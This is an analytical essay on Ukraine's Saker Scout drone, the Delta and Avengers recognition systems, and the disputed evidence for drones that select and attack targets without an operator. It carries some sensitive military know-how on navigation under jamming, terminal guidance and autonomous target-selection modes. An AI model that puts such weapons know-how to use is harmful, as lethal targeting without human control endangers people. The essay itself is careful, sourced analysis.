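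As another partial answer, a drone can store detections and deliver them when the link returns or after it lands. This works well for fixed targets such as trenches and bunkers, but badly for a rocket launcher that drives off after firing. The same approach can help on the ground. Andreasen recommends that American units practise with local copies of the map, which would stay available during an outage and synchronise later. Neither the ministry's notice nor the company's profiles specify whether the Scout stores detections, or what its messages contain.

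### Avengers and recognition inside Delta

The ministry built recognition into Delta itself. Vezha ("tower") is a program that brings live drone video into command posts. A Territorial Defence battalion originally wrote it, and the ministry added it to Delta in 2024. Avengers, software from the ministry's innovation centre, marks what it finds in the video. Espreso's *Ukraine's Defense Forces detect 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment weekly* reported in September 2024 that, according to the ministry, Avengers was detecting 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment a week. That is about 52,000 a month, less than a tenth of the number of objects that people were then entering by hand, though the two figures may not count the same things. One vehicle can also appear in several videos, so 12,000 detections probably means far fewer vehicles.

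Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* (2026) that Avengers now detects 70% of enemy targets. Andreasen makes the narrower and more plausible claim that the software detects 70% of the vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, taking about 2.2 seconds for each detection. The 70% figure measures recall. Neither source gives the precision, so the number of false alarms that reviewers have to dismiss is unknown.

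A cheap quadcopter with no recognition software can feed Vezha as long as its video gets through, and a drone with good onboard software may never connect to Delta, as Andreasen points out. A Scout could therefore contribute to Delta just by sending video. Its own software would matter most where the link is too poor for video. In September 2024, a year after the Scout's approval, Chernohorenko still described putting the ministry's AI on drones as a future plan. She was talking about the ministry's own software, but her remark makes it less likely that automatic reports from Scouts had become an important source for the map.

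The ministry opened the training side of the system to Ukrainian companies on 10 August 2026, according to OECD's *Ukraine Grants Defense Firms Access to AI Platform for Autonomous Military Drones* (2026). The platform, Avengers Labs, holds 5 million labelled frames, most of them from Delta. Companies that pass checks for Russian ties and sanctions and sign a licence can train their own models without direct access to sensitive databases. The UK government signed an agreement for access the same month. Saker's developers stood out in 2022 because their recognition model was trained on real footage of hidden Russian vehicles. Any approved competitor can now train a model on data that the ministry considers almost impossible for a private company to collect.

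In its listing for business partners, Twist Robotics says that it developed a universal dataset for detecting military objects "which powered the success of Avengers". If so, the company's most important contribution to Delta was this set of labelled pictures, which had little to do with the Scout. The ministry credits Avengers to its own innovation centre, and its announcement of Avengers Labs doesn't mention Twist Robotics or Saker.

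Both accounts could be true. The centre might have trained an early version on the company's images before Delta had supplied enough of its own, and this could have begun with the cooperation reported in 2022. Even a fairly small dataset could have been valuable, because careful labelling is the expensive part of building one. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard said in Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* that the quality of the data and labels matters far more than that of the model. But the company's own statement is the only evidence for the claim, and the listing gives neither the size of the dataset nor the date the ministry received it.

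## Attacking without an operator when the link is jammed

Jamming that stops a Scout from sending its detections to Delta also stops its pilot from steering it or ordering an attack. In October 2023 the press reported that Saker had a drone that could carry on and attack by itself despite jamming. The claim is hard to assess because "autonomous" can refer to three abilities, and a drone can have one without the others.

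### Navigation, terminal guidance and target selection

Navigation without satellite signals keeps a drone on its route when jamming blocks GPS. The ministry's notice mentioned inertial guidance. The maker's exhibitor profile, listed under the Ukrainian Association of Defense and Security Industry, also describes map-based navigation that complements "visual-inertial odometry", which estimates movement from motion sensors and from how the ground shifts between camera frames. If the radio link also fails, such a drone can finish its route or fly home, but it has no target unless a person gave it one before the link broke. Navigation without satellite signals is the best supported of the three abilities, since the ministry named it and the company still sells navigation products.

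The drone's inertial system could also explain some claims that sound more dramatic. Robophilosophy, summarising Forbes, reports that Saker's drones remain operational "even in areas of radio jamming", which would be true even if they could only find their way home. Valerii Riabykh told Espreso that the drone "can bypass enemy electronic warfare systems" immediately after mentioning its inertial system.

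Terminal guidance takes over near the target. A person chooses the target while the video link still works, and the drone finishes the attack if the link fails. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), the software stores an image of the target and stays locked on even if the target moves. If a drone flying at 20 metres per second loses its link 300 metres from a vehicle, it has to fly itself for 15 seconds. A vehicle moving at 5 metres per second covers 75 metres in that time, so the software must follow the vehicle instead of holding a straight course.

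CSIS credits autonomous navigation, in which it includes this last stretch, with raising the success rate of strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. If every drone has the same chance of success, the average number needed for one hit is 1 divided by that chance, or five to ten drones at the old rate and fewer than two at the new one. CSIS gives similar figures, a fall from eight or nine drones to one or two.

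The Institute for the Study of War describes worse results. Footage from January 2024 showed a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone, lock onto an armoured vehicle but swerve at the last moment into a pile of debris. In May 2025, a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years called it "raw". He said it normally worked on fixed-wing drones, but crews struggled to get quadcopters close enough to a target, and FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 m.

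None of the 2022 or 2023 statements about the Scout clearly describes terminal guidance. The closest is the developers' 2022 plan to switch a drone to a one-way attack if the target was important enough, but they did not say who would steer the drone.

With autonomous target selection, the operator gives the drone an area to search and the kinds of object to attack, and the software picks a specific vehicle after launch. If the link breaks, the drone can still attack, but nobody can call off the attack or check whether the vehicle is a wreck, a decoy or friendly. The evidence that the Scout can do this is what the company told the press in October 2023. DailyAI reported that the drone could be "instructed to find and attack targets autonomously".

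### The American definition of an autonomous weapon

Researchers most often borrow their definition of an autonomous weapon from the U.S. Department of Defense directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, the weapon can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator, even if the operator can override it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the definition depends mainly on the operator's role in choosing targets and deciding to attack, and much less on how sophisticated the technology is. A cheap quadcopter can therefore qualify even though an advanced guided missile does not.

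Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Terminal guidance falls into this category. A particular formation of tanks is a specific group, but a type or model of tank is not. The Scout's classification depends mostly on this distinction. If a crew sent the drone to attack any tank it found in an area, the drone would be acting as an autonomous weapon, because nobody had selected the tank.

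A Scout mission might count as semi-autonomous under the directive if a Ukrainian crew had already found a column of vehicles and sent the drone to that spot. The directive puts homing weapons that lock onto a target only after launch in that category if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the weapon will detect only the targets the operator selected. The October accounts describe a drone that searches an area, but they don't describe any mission it flew.

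The 2012 version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* explicitly addressed jamming, requiring designers of semi-autonomous drones to make sure that a drone that lost its link did not select and attack new targets. A Scout in the reported attack mode would do what that rule was meant to prevent. Under the 2023 version, an American drone with such a mode would need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, unless the department waived the requirement for urgent military need.

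These rules don't bind Ukraine, and CSIS reported in March 2025 that Ukraine had no formal definition of its own. Ukrainian sources often used "autonomous" for any unmanned vehicle, or for one that could navigate or aim by itself. A company spokesperson might therefore honestly call a drone autonomous when the directive would call it semi-autonomous. The phrase DailyAI quoted is more specific, since a drone that has to "find" its target does more than follow one.

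### From a commander's order to the drone's own choice

The company and the ministry gave different accounts of who decides to attack.

| Statement | Who decides to attack | Combat use mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Developers to Onet, July 2022, as summarised by Mezha | A commander at headquarters | Bombing by drones that carried the software |
| Ministry of Defence, September 2023 | Staff at a command post, after receiving the coordinates | None |
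| Company spokesperson, October 2023, as reported by DailyAI and The Decoder | The operator, or the drone itself in one mode | The autonomous mode, on a "small scale" |

These statements could all be true. The ministry may have described the system's normal use and left out an experimental mode, or the company may have added the mode later. But the September notice, as Mazurenko quotes it, doesn't support the October claim, so the ministry's approval of the drone isn't evidence that it also approved attacks without an operator.

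The Decoder reported in October that the drone attacked only objects such as tanks, and that there were no confirmed casualties. DailyAI reported the same month that official data was lacking but that the strikes were almost certainly killing soldiers. Both accounts can be true, because a bomb that destroys an occupied tank will probably kill its crew even if the software targets only the vehicle. According to DailyAI, the spokesperson acknowledged that the autonomous mode was less reliable than operation with a human involved, but argued that it had proved effective and that there was no need to wait until it was perfect.

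The reports differ slightly on what happened. DailyAI describes two autonomous modes, one for reconnaissance and one for attack, then says the Scout had "already seen action in autonomous mode", which could mean either. The Decoder reports that the company confirmed small-scale tests of the autonomous mode, and that New Scientist considered this the first confirmed use of a "killer robot". Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine deploying attack drones without human oversight?* is the clearest, reporting that company officials confirmed use of the attack mode. But it was commenting on press reports from the preceding days, so it may not be independent confirmation.

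### How the claim grew

The claims had already begun to grow in the first articles. DailyAI wrote in its headline that drones "are killing Russian soldiers autonomously", presenting a probable consequence as a recorded fact. Unmanned Airspace called the press reports sensationalised "to a degree" and pointed out that artillery shells also kill people the gunner never saw. But its photo caption described the Scout as in use "in significant volume", which readers could easily take to refer to the autonomous attacks in the headline. Robophilosophy wrote that the developers had confirmed autonomous strikes on "Russian forces", a phrase that covers soldiers as well as tanks.

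Later accounts extended the Scout's targets from vehicles to people. Foreign Affairs' *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, published in 2024, described the Scout as a weapon that made "its own decisions about who to kill on the battlefield". The essay attributed this to Saker, kept the detail about the small scale and began to qualify the claim in its next sentence. The earlier October reports had described software that chose among vehicles, but "who" implied that it chose among people. In October 2024, *U.S. Based AI Firm Helps Ukraine Identify Russian Targets*, the article that gave the Scout an 80% hit rate, listed Russian personnel among the things the drone could identify.

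Some publications also read more into the ministry's approval than the ministry had stated. In September 2023, Shephard Media added "engagement" to the ministry's account of detection. The next year, Defence Connect's *Out of the loop* went further and suggested that the approval of "independently targeting" drones might have quietly removed humans from the loop. Translation may have contributed to this reading. In Mezha's English version of the notice, the flagship drone "controlled" the FPV drones, which could suggest that it ordered them to attack. Shephard Media wrote that the FPV drones were "adjusted" according to coordinates from the flagship, which describes ordinary spotting.

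### The evidence for autonomous attacks in 2023

DailyAI, The Decoder and Unmanned Airspace give no date, place, military unit or video for an autonomous attack by a Scout. The Decoder quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, as saying in July 2023 that AI would "help to effectively recognize and then destroy Russian targets", but this could equally describe a drone whose pilot gives the order to attack. Fedorov also called autonomous weapons "logical and inevitable", but that was a prediction and doesn't show that anyone had used them.

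Even a video of a drone attacking a tank would not settle whether a pilot or the software chose the target, because the attack looks much the same either way. The drone's own log would be better evidence if it showed when the drone received its last command and when it selected a target. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that weapons working without a data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds. This is certainly true of a drone that blows itself up. A Scout that dropped its bombs and flew home could have brought back a recording, although the army might have had good reasons to keep it secret.

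Two surveys of the battlefield provide some evidence against the claim. CSIS concluded in March 2025 that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield", mainly because the technology was not ready. But it defined autonomy strictly, as the ability to achieve goals with little or no supervision in complex and unpredictable environments. A drone that searched one field and bombed the first tank it recognised could fall short of that definition and still be an autonomous weapon under the American directive. More relevantly, CSIS also found that Ukrainian systems "typically" did not find, select and attack targets independently. That makes regular autonomous attacks by Scouts unlikely, though "typically" allows for exceptions.

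The Institute for the Study of War reached a similar view in June 2025. It found that neither side had used AI drones "at scale", which doesn't rule out limited use. Its chronology also casts some doubt on Saker's claim, because it dates the Ukrainian forces' demonstration of machine-vision drones, which follow a target a person has chosen, to March 2024, five months after Saker reported using a more advanced function. If the Scout had been selecting targets reliably in 2023, it is surprising that other developers were having so much trouble with simpler guidance in 2025, even though a small firm can be ahead of its competitors and bombing a parked vehicle from above may be easier than chasing a moving one.

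Saker's account can be defended against both surveys. The company knew what its drones had done, while researchers asking about the whole battlefield could easily have missed a few secret missions. The spokesperson also volunteered that the mode had been used only on a small scale and was less reliable than a human operator, which a company trying to exaggerate would probably have left out.

This makes a handful of trial attacks plausible, but it doesn't show that they succeeded or how much the software did in them. The company had a product to sell and stood to benefit from a reputation for being first. Without an account of even one mission, outsiders can't tell whether the drone searched a wide area or flew to a place where its crew already expected to find a tank.

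### The 2024 test near Chasiv Yar

In June 2026 the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy gave New Scientist a more detailed account of a later case, a test of ten quadcopters near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that the crew switched them to a mode in which the drones searched for targets with no connection to an operator, not even video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones flew over the area afterwards, and the team concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

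Small Wars Journal dates the test to around the middle of 2024 and notes that Kyiv has not officially confirmed it. The account still comes from one person in the industry, but it includes a place, an approximate date, a number of drones and a result, none of which Saker gave in its October 2023 statements. If the account is accurate, Ukrainian engineers were able to make small drones find and attack targets by themselves less than a year after Saker's claim. The test would also have stayed out of public view for two years, including while CSIS was preparing its survey, which strengthens the case that surveys could have missed the Scout.

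The test would not show that the technology worked well. Ten drones produced only three reported targets, and Tom's Hardware describes the mission as a one-off. One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown the military advantage of keeping humans in the loop. That is possible, but commanders could also have stopped for legal or political reasons. Neither account connects the test to Saker, so it adds no direct evidence about the Scout.

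### Ukraine's rule on the final stage of an attack

The two articles describe the Ukrainian rule differently. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine prohibits the use of AI "during the final stage of target interception". Taken literally, this would ban terminal guidance, which Ukrainian forces use openly; CSIS reports that they began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024. Tom's Hardware describes a narrower ban, on fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage, and says officials were discussing with defence companies how to relax it.

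The narrower version of the rule is easier to reconcile with what Ukraine buys. It might not cover a Scout that attacked only tanks, although the tanks would usually have crews. Neither article includes the date the rule took effect, so it may not have applied in 2023. A ban would make regular autonomous attacks less likely and give anyone who had carried them out a reason to keep quiet. It wouldn't prove that none took place, particularly since Kokhanovskyy described a test that seems to have broken the rule or preceded it.

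### Autonomous drones since 2025

Evidence that drones can select their own targets has grown since the CSIS survey, especially for Russian drones. According to a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert cited by the Institute for the Study of War, one Russian drone flew in groups of two to six, navigated by the terrain, selected its own targets and needed no operator to authorise the strike. Russian forces were reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day. At about the same time, Fedorov announced a Ukrainian mothership that could find targets and strike them with two FPV drones up to 300 km away. The institute considered it unclear how effective or autonomous the mothership drones were, since they were still being tested in battle.

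CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from mid-2026, names Russia's V2U as the drone that has come closest to full autonomy. The paper states that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", but later that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". These statements contradict each other unless "end-to-end" means more than selecting and attacking a target. CSIS does describe a more ambitious machine that receives a goal, plans its own route and works out how to strike. Even if the Scout did everything its makers reported in 2023, it might not meet that standard.

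Interviews with people who build and fly these drones show the same confusion. Euromaidan Press' 2026 article *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* draws on more than a dozen such interviews and concludes that no single weapon yet navigates, detects, selects and strikes targets on its own. But one interviewee, a drone developer for the National Guard known as Walrus, said that both sides "already have this capability" and were not using it widely.

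An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly failed in battlefield tests to detect targets that good pilots could see. He said the software missed Russian tanks in a field, for example, even though its developers had trained it on such footage. He was not talking about the Scout, but his experience makes the company's 2023 concession about reliability easy to believe.
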